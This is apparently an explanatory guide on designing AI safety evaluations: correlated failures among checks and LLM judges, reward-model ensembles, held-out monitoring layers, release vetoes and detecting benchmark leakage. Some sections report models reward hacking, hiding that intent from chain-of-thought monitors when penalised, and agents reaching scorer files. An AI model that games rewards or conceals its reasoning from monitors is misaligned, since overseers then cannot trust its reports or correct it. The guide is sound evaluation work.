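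Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities, so using two universities did not solve the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment.

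About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One possible explanation is that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves those that many people make. A stack of checks has the same effect. In the example with the 5% blind spot, 99.7% of the bad models that pass all three checks are in the blind spot, so more checks like those three would catch almost none of them.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. They had originally concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless, and that conclusion covered one small program.

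Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

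Changing the coding tool or language helped only modestly. Two faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) when they came from different tools, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) when they came from the same tool.

Voting still reduced errors. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But these figures overstate the benefit of voting. One very poor program caused more than half of all individual failures, so outvoting it accounts for much of the gain. And 27 of the 48 programs had no failures. Any group with at least two of them could not fail, which explains 10,296 of the perfect groups. Of the other 7,000 groups, only 1,548 (22%) were perfect. Several imperfect checks can correct one another's errors, but most of these groups still failed at least once.

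### Language models as judges

The same question arises whenever a panel of language models scores a test. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered, and their most common answer counted as correct.

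If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli measured a correlation (φ) of 0.39 between the judges' errors, so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked.

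Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same one, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%, but a team needs some correct answers already to know which member is best.

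These judges are now old, and on ambiguous sentences the "correct" answer is just the popular one. But ambiguity doesn't explain the result, because nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, they were equivalent to 2.0. By a rougher estimate, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tasks, which is a good argument for keeping some human raters on a panel.

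A strict voting rule can also be less strict than it sounds. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used five recent models from five companies as judges and counted an attack as successful only if four of them agreed. In an earlier panel of three, one judge had confirmed nearly every suspected success, so it added almost nothing. In the new panel, four judges agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts. The fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with them on only 53% to 59% because it rated far fewer answers as harmful.

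The panel confirmed 47% of the attempts it judged, while Gemini rated only 20% harmful. In more than half of the confirmed cases, Gemini must have rated the attempt not harmful while the other four rated it harmful. Without correct answers to compare against, these figures can't show whether Gemini was too lenient or the other four shared a mistake. A team with such a panel should have people check a sample of the cases in which one judge disagrees with the rest, and some in which all five agree, since all five could be making the same mistake.

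### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also train an ensemble of several reward models and combine their scores. The models usually learn from the same preference ratings but start from different random settings. Developers then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

Using an ensemble of reward models reduces overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a set-up like that of the 2022 scaling experiments, again with a reward model in place of human raters. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement between its models almost eliminated the decline in true quality under best-of-n sampling. With reinforcement learning, these methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

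In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training. Language models trained against the ensembles still learned to exploit some errors, because every member shared them.

Averaging k reward models divides the variance of their independent errors by k but does not reduce the error they share, which limits the benefit of adding models. If half of the variance of each model's error is shared, an average of five models has a typical error 23% smaller than that of one model, and an average of a thousand has one only 29% smaller.

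Reward models trained on the same ratings mostly share the errors that come from raters' habits. If the refund shop's raters choose the apologetic reply 55% of the time, every reward model trained on their ratings is likely to learn to reward apologies. Because the models agree, a penalty for disagreement won't reduce this bias, and neither will retraining them with new random settings. The shop needs ratings collected in another way, or a check that doesn't depend on ratings.

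### What should differ between layers

Each of the following differences removes one possible source of shared errors.

| What differs | Shared error it can remove | Example for the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A type of case missing from every test | Replay real conversations as well as running invented prompts |
| Method | A failure that one way of testing can't detect | Compare refunds in the payment records with the policy, without reading any replies |
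| Model family | A mistake common to one developer's models | Have another company's model score the replies |
| People | One team's assumptions about what customers want | Ask customer-service staff who did not write the suite to write new cases |
| Employer | Pressure from management to release | Hire an outside tester |
| Incentive | A personal gain from a pass | Pay the tester the same whatever the result |

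No experiment has ranked all six, but a different model family alone is a poor guarantee of independence, given how similar the errors were in both 2026 studies. A different method looks more promising. For example, a payment record shows whether the shop paid a refund, whatever the assistant's tone. But it can't reveal a promise that the shop never honoured, so the shop still needs someone to read replies.

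A team can measure how much its checks overlap by planting faults. It could build 40 versions of its assistant, each with a different known fault, and run every check on all of them. If two checks each miss four versions and their misses are independent, they should have about 0.4 misses in common on average. If they have three in common, adding the second check catches only one of the four faults that the first missed.

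A team can plant only the faults it has thought of. To show with 95% confidence that a stack of checks misses fewer than 0.1% of bad models, the team would also have to test about 3,000 bad versions and catch every one with at least one check. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about programs that must almost never fail. Experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level of reliability, and Butler and Finelli thought the arguments for assuming it without experiments were too weak. A manager who sees a figure of 0.1% should therefore ask whether the team measured it or multiplied the miss rates of three checks, which assumes that the checks fail independently.

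### Keeping one layer out of training

As with red-team prompts, once a check's result is used in the reward, a pass no longer shows whether the model has improved or has only learned to satisfy the check. Another check with the same blind spot can't show which happened, so at least one layer has to be kept out of training.

The clearest evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a monitor reading this reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task, than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The paper also found that models penalised in training for mentioning a hack in their reasoning can learn to "hide their intent while continuing to misbehave" (quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*).

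Google has since reported figures for this effect. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. This was a small run and not part of any production model, according to an extract from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reproduced by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

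If those features are a fair measure of hacking, the figures can be combined. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model discussed roughly 89 and did not mention the other 11. By the end there were about 126 hacks, of which it discussed 80 and did not mention 46. A monitor that looked for openly discussed hacks would have reported a fall of about 10%, and one that counted suspicious words would have reported a much larger fall, even though the total number of hacks rose by about a quarter.

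In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible to the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two small runs. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Leaving the layer out of the reward may not protect it completely. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments that penalised a model only for what it wrote in its final answer. When the model was penalised for admitting there that it had cheated, it also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. A held-out layer is therefore safer if it checks something quite unlike what training rewards. This gives the shop another reason to prefer payment records to a second reader of replies.

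Screens for training data have the same weakness as other known checks. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data written to pass a known safety screen can do so and still make a model misaligned.

Accidents can also break the separation. Redwood Research described the error that exposed some of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to its reward, the same kind of mistake as Google's. The most tempting breach, however, is to deliberately add the held-out layer to the reward after it finds a serious fault, because the finding shows that the layer works. The team should find and fix the cause of the fault instead. If it does put the layer into training, it needs a new held-out layer to replace it.

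### How a veto wears out

A check that never enters training can still lose its value if developers keep submitting models until one passes. Suppose a check misses 10% of bad models, and a team submits ten bad candidates. The chance that the check stops all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so at least one has a 65% chance of getting through, even if the team learns nothing from the rejections.

The same formula gives a limit on retries. If a check misses a fraction m of bad models, the chance that at least one of n bad candidates passes is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. To keep this below a chosen risk L, the number of candidates must satisfy

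n ≤ log(1 − L) / log(1 − m)

For small risks this is close to L/m.

| Share of bad models the check misses | Candidates allowed at 5% risk | Candidates allowed at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 2 |
| 1% | 5 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 223 |

The zero means that a single bad candidate has a 10% chance of passing, so this check can't meet a 5% limit by itself. Using the table also requires knowing m, and a shared blind spot makes m for the whole stack much larger than the product of the individual checks' values. With the 5% blind spot from earlier, three checks together allow one candidate at 5% risk, if the team rounds generously, and four candidates at 20% risk.

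The formula assumes that each candidate has an independent chance of wrongly passing the check. Resubmitting an unchanged model adds no risk if the check always gives that model the same result. But if the team learns why each candidate failed and adjusts the next one to pass, the risk grows faster than in the table.

Nine rejections are evidence about a team's methods, even though its tenth candidate may be better than the first nine. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the team's methods are sound and half of its candidates are good, and a 20% chance that something in its training makes every candidate bad. Good models always pass the check, and bad ones pass 10% of the time. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is bad is 13%. If nine fail and the tenth passes, the chance that the tenth is bad is 96%. The check and its verdict are the same in both cases, so a report that gives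 only the final pass leaves out the nine failures that account for the difference.

The evaluator should therefore set the limit on retries before the first submission and count every candidate, including those the developer withdrew. After a rejection, the developer should have to explain the cause and show what it changed. When the retries run out, the next candidate needs a check that the earlier ones did not face. Real repairs take several attempts, so a tight limit will sometimes delay a good model. The developer can reduce these delays by experimenting on practice tests and saving the veto check for versions it intends to release.

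### Who holds the veto

An internal team is usually best placed to find faults. It can see the model's full reasoning, its training history and real conversations, which make methods such as deployment simulation much more accurate. It can also test early, when faults are easier to fix. But its members work for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI's testers noticed something off about GPT-4o, and the company released it anyway. A team that can only give advice does not count as a layer in the calculations above, because it cannot stop a release.

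Outside evaluators have a different employer and can bring methods that the developer has not thought of. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cybersecurity, and for harmful manipulation. However, testing a model does not give outside evaluators the power to block it. Where the developer decides what to do with the findings, outside testing improves the evidence but does not change the developer's incentive.

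There are reasonable objections to giving outsiders a veto. Outsiders usually have less access and less time, so they miss more and may raise more false alarms. They do not bear the consequences of delaying a useful model. They may also depend on the developer for access and for their next contract, in which case they have the same incentive as its employees.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. They reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. This is strong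 evidence that an auditor's independence depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, although the experiment changed several things at once and measuring pollution is easier than judging a language model.

Governments are starting to require audits of AI developers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

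An annual audit is well suited to checking things that testing the finished model can't reveal, such as how many candidates the developer submitted, whether held-out prompts entered the training data, and who overruled an objection. The developer also can't cancel a legally required audit when it expects a bad result.

A developer may release several models in the year between two audits, though, and an audit after release can't prevent the release of the model it examines. Developers will also learn what auditors look for. If auditors mostly check paperwork, developers will produce good paperwork, and the audit will become another visible test. Auditors can make this harder by choosing a few releases at random and rerunning some of the checks themselves.

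These are arguments for dividing the work. The refund shop could let its own team run most of the tests and give the veto to its head of complaints, whose pay does not depend on the launch date. An outside tester could keep one hidden suite and allow two submissions per release. The director could overrule either of them, but only in writing, and the auditor would read all of these decisions at the end of the year.

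## Finding out whether a test has been learned, and what to do then

Prompts can leak through logs, contractors or synthetic training data without anyone noticing. The most direct way to check is to write a second test and see whether the model does worse on it. A gap between the two scores can have several causes, so the comparison needs a control.

### Comparing the old test with a fresh one

Suppose the refund shop's suite has grown to 500 prompts and the assistant now fails only 1% of them. The audit has four steps:

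1. Write 500 fresh prompts to the old specification, with the same mix of problems, lengths and tones. This is a parallel form.
2. Don't try the prompts on the current assistant while writing them. If the writers keep the ones it fails, the fresh set will be harder for this assistant by design.
3. Run both sets with the same settings. Have the same scorer judge the replies without knowing which set each came from.
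4. Subtract one failure rate from the other and work out how much of the gap could be chance.

Say the assistant fails 5 old prompts (1%) and 20 fresh ones (4%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.01 × 0.99/500 + 0.04 × 0.96/500) = 0.0098

or about one percentage point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 3-point gap, from about 1.1 to 4.9 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 100 prompts in each set, the interval would run from −1.3 to 7.3 and the shop could conclude very little. Many published comparisons leave this step out. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

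A parallel form can show that a model has learned particular items, but not that it has learned the type of task, because knowing the type of task helps equally on both sets. To test for that, evaluators also have to change the format or the kind of problem.

### Checking whether the fresh prompts are harder

The fresh prompts may simply be harder. To find out, the shop can run both sets on a model that finished training before anyone wrote the old set. That model can't have learned either one, so any gap it shows comes from difficulty or chance. Here are three possible results:

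| | Fails old prompts | Fails fresh prompts | Gap | Increase in the odds of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.1-fold |
| Older model, result A | 8% | 9% | 1 point | 1.1-fold |
| Older model, result B | 8% | 11% | 3 points | 1.4-fold |
| Older model, result C | 8% | 26% | 18 points | 4.0-fold |

Result A suggests that the assistant has learned the old prompts, and result C suggests that the fresh ones are harder for any model. Result B is easy to misread because both gaps are 3 points, even though the fresh prompts raised the assistant's odds of failing much more than the older model's. When two models fail at very different rates, it is usually better to compare odds than point gaps, although this assumes that harder prompts multiply every model's odds by about the same amount.

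The conclusion can depend on the scale. In result A, the assistant's increase in odds is 3.6 times the older model's, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 11, which excludes 1, the value for no difference. In points, the assistant's gap is 2 points larger, but the interval of −2 to 6 includes 0, so there may be no difference. The shop should therefore choose the scale before it sees the results. It would need about 2,000 prompts in each set for the difference in points to be clear too.

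The older model also must not have been used to build either set. Many red-team suites consist of prompts chosen because they made an earlier model fail. That model will fail the old prompts unusually often, which makes the fresh ones look easier than they are. Evaluators may then attribute a gap in scores to learning when it was caused by a difference in difficulty.

Sometimes no suitable older model is available, often because the provider has withdrawn it. If the shop kept spare prompts when it wrote the original set, and chose at random which to use, it can run the spares, which differ from the old set only by chance. AILuminate's reserve prompts could serve a similar purpose, since Ghosh and colleagues describe monitoring them for signs of overfitting. If the suite has stayed private, models from companies that never received it can also serve as controls. Otherwise, people can rate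 the difficulty of a shuffled sample from both sets. This is weaker evidence, because prompts that look equally hard to people may not be equally hard for a model. If none of these is possible, the shop should report the gap and say that it doesn't know the cause.

### GSM1k and comparisons on safety tests

The best-known early comparison was GSM1k in 2024. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new school mathematics problems and matched them to the public benchmark GSM8K on measures such as the number of solution steps and how often people solved them. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) treats such a drop as evidence of possible exposure rather than proof.

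Safety comparisons have produced much larger gaps, but with less careful matching. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested safety filters, which are models that decide whether a request is harmful. The filters judged 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. These are the shares that four of them judged correctly:

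| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only 22% of harmful prompts and correctly passed 97% of harmless ones. At those rates it would score about 27% on the new set even if novelty made no difference, so the mix explains nearly all of its drop. By the same calculation, the mix explains at most 8 of the 57 points Qwen3Guard lost. The new prompts also differed in style, placing the harmful request in a plausible professional setting. Young had no older model as a control and leaves the cause open.

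*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated fresh safety prompts from records of real AI incidents and compared 24 models on old and new tests. Google's Gemma-3 models scored within 1.1 points of each other on the old tests, but on the fresh prompts their scores ranged from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest. The old tests had become too easy to show such differences, but the method also favours prompts on which models disagree, which widens the spread.

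The overall safety rankings on old and fresh tests were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.016. The correlation rose to 0.670 when the old rankings used only the seven tests that measured whether a model refused harmful requests. The other two old tests measured whether its output contained harmful language. An auditor who saw only the first correlation could easily have blamed leakage. Deniz and colleagues warn that disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model or the test is responsible.

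Other results also have more than one possible explanation. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the median refusal rate was 94% for harmful prompts from published safety sets and 65% for reworded prompts. Models may have learned the published wording, or rewording may make harm harder to recognise. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) found that safety classifiers did far better on ten public sets than on its own internal ones. It concludes that the public sets are close to saturation, meaning strong classifiers score too high on them to be told apart. That would happen if the classifiers had learned the sets or if the sets were easy.

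### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug, changes the code, and passes if the change satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers screened an earlier version for faulty problems, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same.

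One reason was that the tests rejected correct work. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a particular function name or checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. The faulty problems made up 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

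The other reason was evidence that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning included when the software had introduced it. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, adapting its questions over 15 turns. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. A second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answers in the strongest cases.

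This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. It doesn't show how much memory raised their scores, because OpenAI ran no parallel form and didn't publish the share of problems that leaked. But the two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a detail that the problem doesn't state, remembering the original fix is one of the few ways to pass, so higher scores near the top of the scale increasingly reflect recall.

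OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same procedure found fewer and milder signs of exposure. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when two models were tested on altered versions of 89 DeepSWE tasks, success rates fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for one model and from 83.8% to 68.0% for the other. Both models may have learned the originals, but success rates could also fall this much if the alterations made the tasks harder.

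### Other signs of a leak

The clearest sign that a model has learned a test is that it writes out test items that weren't in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four public base models a few solved examples and one question, then let them keep writing. It counted a match only if the whole question and answer were the same. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, together with their reference solutions, including a typo in one case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

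Even this strict rule can produce false alarms. On WinoGrande, whose items come in near-identical pairs, it flagged 13% to 14% of the test as leaked for all four models, possibly because a model can reconstruct one item in a pair from the other. In a looser probe, the tester asks a model to fill in a missing part of an item. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that models could sometimes do this even on newly generated problems. A tester should therefore run the probe on fresh items too and use the success rate on those items as the baseline.

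The probe can also miss items that a model has learned but doesn't recite. To correct for leaks, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every reproduced item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. But on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of the questions and still got about 97% of the others right. It may know the science, or it may have memorised those questions too. Fresh questions are still the better test, because the corrected average marks a model down for reproduced questions it could have answered without having seen them, and gives full credit for answers it memorised but doesn't recite.

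Marker strings, also called canaries, are random text that testers put in a test file. Developers can filter out any document that contains one, and testers can check whether a finished model can complete it. The chance of guessing a random 12-digit number is one in a trillion, so a correct completion is close to proof that the file, or a copy of it, entered training. Failure to complete the marker proves little, because someone may have copied the prompts without it. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend markers but give no error rates for them. They also suggest hiding markers in parts of the test environment that an agent has no reason to open. If the agent repeats one, it has accessed something it shouldn't have, and its score isn't reliable.

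Changes in rank are a weaker sign that a test has been learned. If two models truly fail 2% and 3% of prompts, two clean sets of 500 prompts would disagree about which model is better roughly a quarter of the time. Real differences in ability can also change a ranking. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on two versions of a programming benchmark. SWE-2 ranked third on the old version with 50.0% and last on the new one with 23.9%. But Cognition had made the new version harder and broader, so SWE-2 may just be worse at large tasks.

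Finally, scores may improve while complaints barely fall. Suppose the assistant's failure rate on the test falls from 3% to 1%, while complaints to the shop about invented rules fall from 40 a month to 38. If the assistant had improved as much with customers, the shop would expect about 13. The gap between 13 and 38 is too large to be chance, but it could have a cause unrelated to the test, such as more customers, a new complaints form or complaints about replies from before the update. It can also mean that the suite leaves out an important problem, such as gifts. Fewer complaints would not prove that the test is sound, because many customers never find out that a rule was invented.

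### Retiring a learned test

The shop should write its rule for retiring a test set before it runs the audit, or it will be tempted to excuse a bad result. A reasonable rule is to retire the set as a measure of safety if the comparison with an older model shows a clear gap, if the prompts turn up in training data, or if nearly every candidate passes everything. Age alone is a poor guide. According to a study that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, but so were 42.9% of those less than two years old.

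A retired set can still work as a regression test, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. A failure still means something is wrong, but a pass is no longer evidence of safety. The shop should relabel the score wherever it appears. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still describes that benchmark but marks it "Flawed".

The next step is to find out how information about the answers reached the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways this can happen, and a private test prevents only the first.

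| What reached the model | How it could happen at the shop | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt itself | A contractor's logs became training data | Search the training data for the prompts and paraphrases of them |
| The material behind the prompt | The shop wrote prompts from real complaints, then trained on the same complaints | Keep those complaints out of training |
| A later event that settled the answer | The shop published its decision on a disputed case in the suite | Replace prompts whose answers have become public |
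| The general pattern | Training included thousands of prompts from the same template | Change the names, amounts and format, and see whether the score holds |
| The answer, during the test | The order look-up tool can open the scorer's files | Read the logs and remove the access |

The shop can also put a different marker in each copy of a hidden set, so that a leaked marker shows whose copy escaped.

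The shop should keep the 20 failures on the fresh set out of training, or it will have to replace that set too. It can write new prompts for the repair instead.

Last, the shop should disclose the gap to anyone who relied on the old score. It could report that the assistant failed 1% of the old prompts and 4% of comparable fresh ones, that the 95% interval for the gap is 1.1 to 4.9 points, and that the route of the leak is unknown. Angulo and colleagues offer a disclosure form that allows "unknown" as an answer, which is better than leaving the question out. None of the 41 documents in their audit addressed all five routes. Their two coders often disagreed about how to classify a document's disclosures, so the form works better as a checklist than as a score.

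### A year's plan for 3,000 prompts

Suppose the shop releases four versions a year and can maintain 3,000 prompts, including the 500 it already has. In January it saves a copy of the current assistant to use as the older model in later audits. It then writes 2,000 new prompts to one specification and randomly splits them into a hidden set and a fresh set of 1,000 each. It writes the remaining 500 during the year.

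| Set | Prompts | Owner | Use | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 500 | Head of development | Training, with prompts based on complaints and known faults | Stop if a known dangerous fault is still unrepaired |
| Regression | 500 | Test engineer | The old suite, run on every version | Stop if a repaired fault has returned |
| Hidden | 1,000 | Outside tester | Up to two submissions per release | Stop if more than 30 prompts fail |
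| Fresh | 1,000, in four batches of 250 | Head of complaints | One unopened batch per release, run only on the final candidate | Stop if the failure rate is more than 2 points above the hidden set's |

The owners are different people so that nobody who trains the assistant also controls the tests that can block its release. Passing the repair or regression set does not count towards release.

An assistant that truly fails 2% of such prompts would pass the hidden set about 99% of the time, and one that fails 4% would pass about 6% of the time. With two submissions, the second assistant would pass at least once about 11% of the time. The hidden set is far too small to rule out rare harms, and doing so requires other kinds of evidence.

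The fresh batches show whether the hidden set has leaked. If it hasn't leaked and the assistant fails 2% of both sets, the 2-point rule will stop a release by mistake about 2% of the time. If the assistant has learned the hidden set and fails 1% of it but 4% of a fresh batch, the rule will catch this about three times in four. When the rule stops a release, the head of complaints runs the January copy on both sets to check whether one is harder. If difficulty doesn't explain the gap, the outside tester retires the hidden set and replaces it with the unopened batches. The shop then has to pay for more fresh prompts or release fewer versions that year.

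Used batches stay out of training until the hidden set is retired. They come from the same specification as the hidden set and the remaining batches, so training on them would teach the assistant that type of prompt and improve its results on both together, which the 2-point rule would not detect. If a batch reveals a dangerous fault, the head of development repairs the fault with new prompts from the repair allowance.

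In December the shop runs its current assistant and the January copy on the hidden set and all four used batches. If two rates were 1% and 4%, each measured on 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference would be about 1.6 to 4.4 points. The shop publishes the result, moves the hidden set into regression testing, and releases the used batches for training. The specification for the next 2,000 prompts should start from the year's complaints, especially those about problems that none of the four sets covered.
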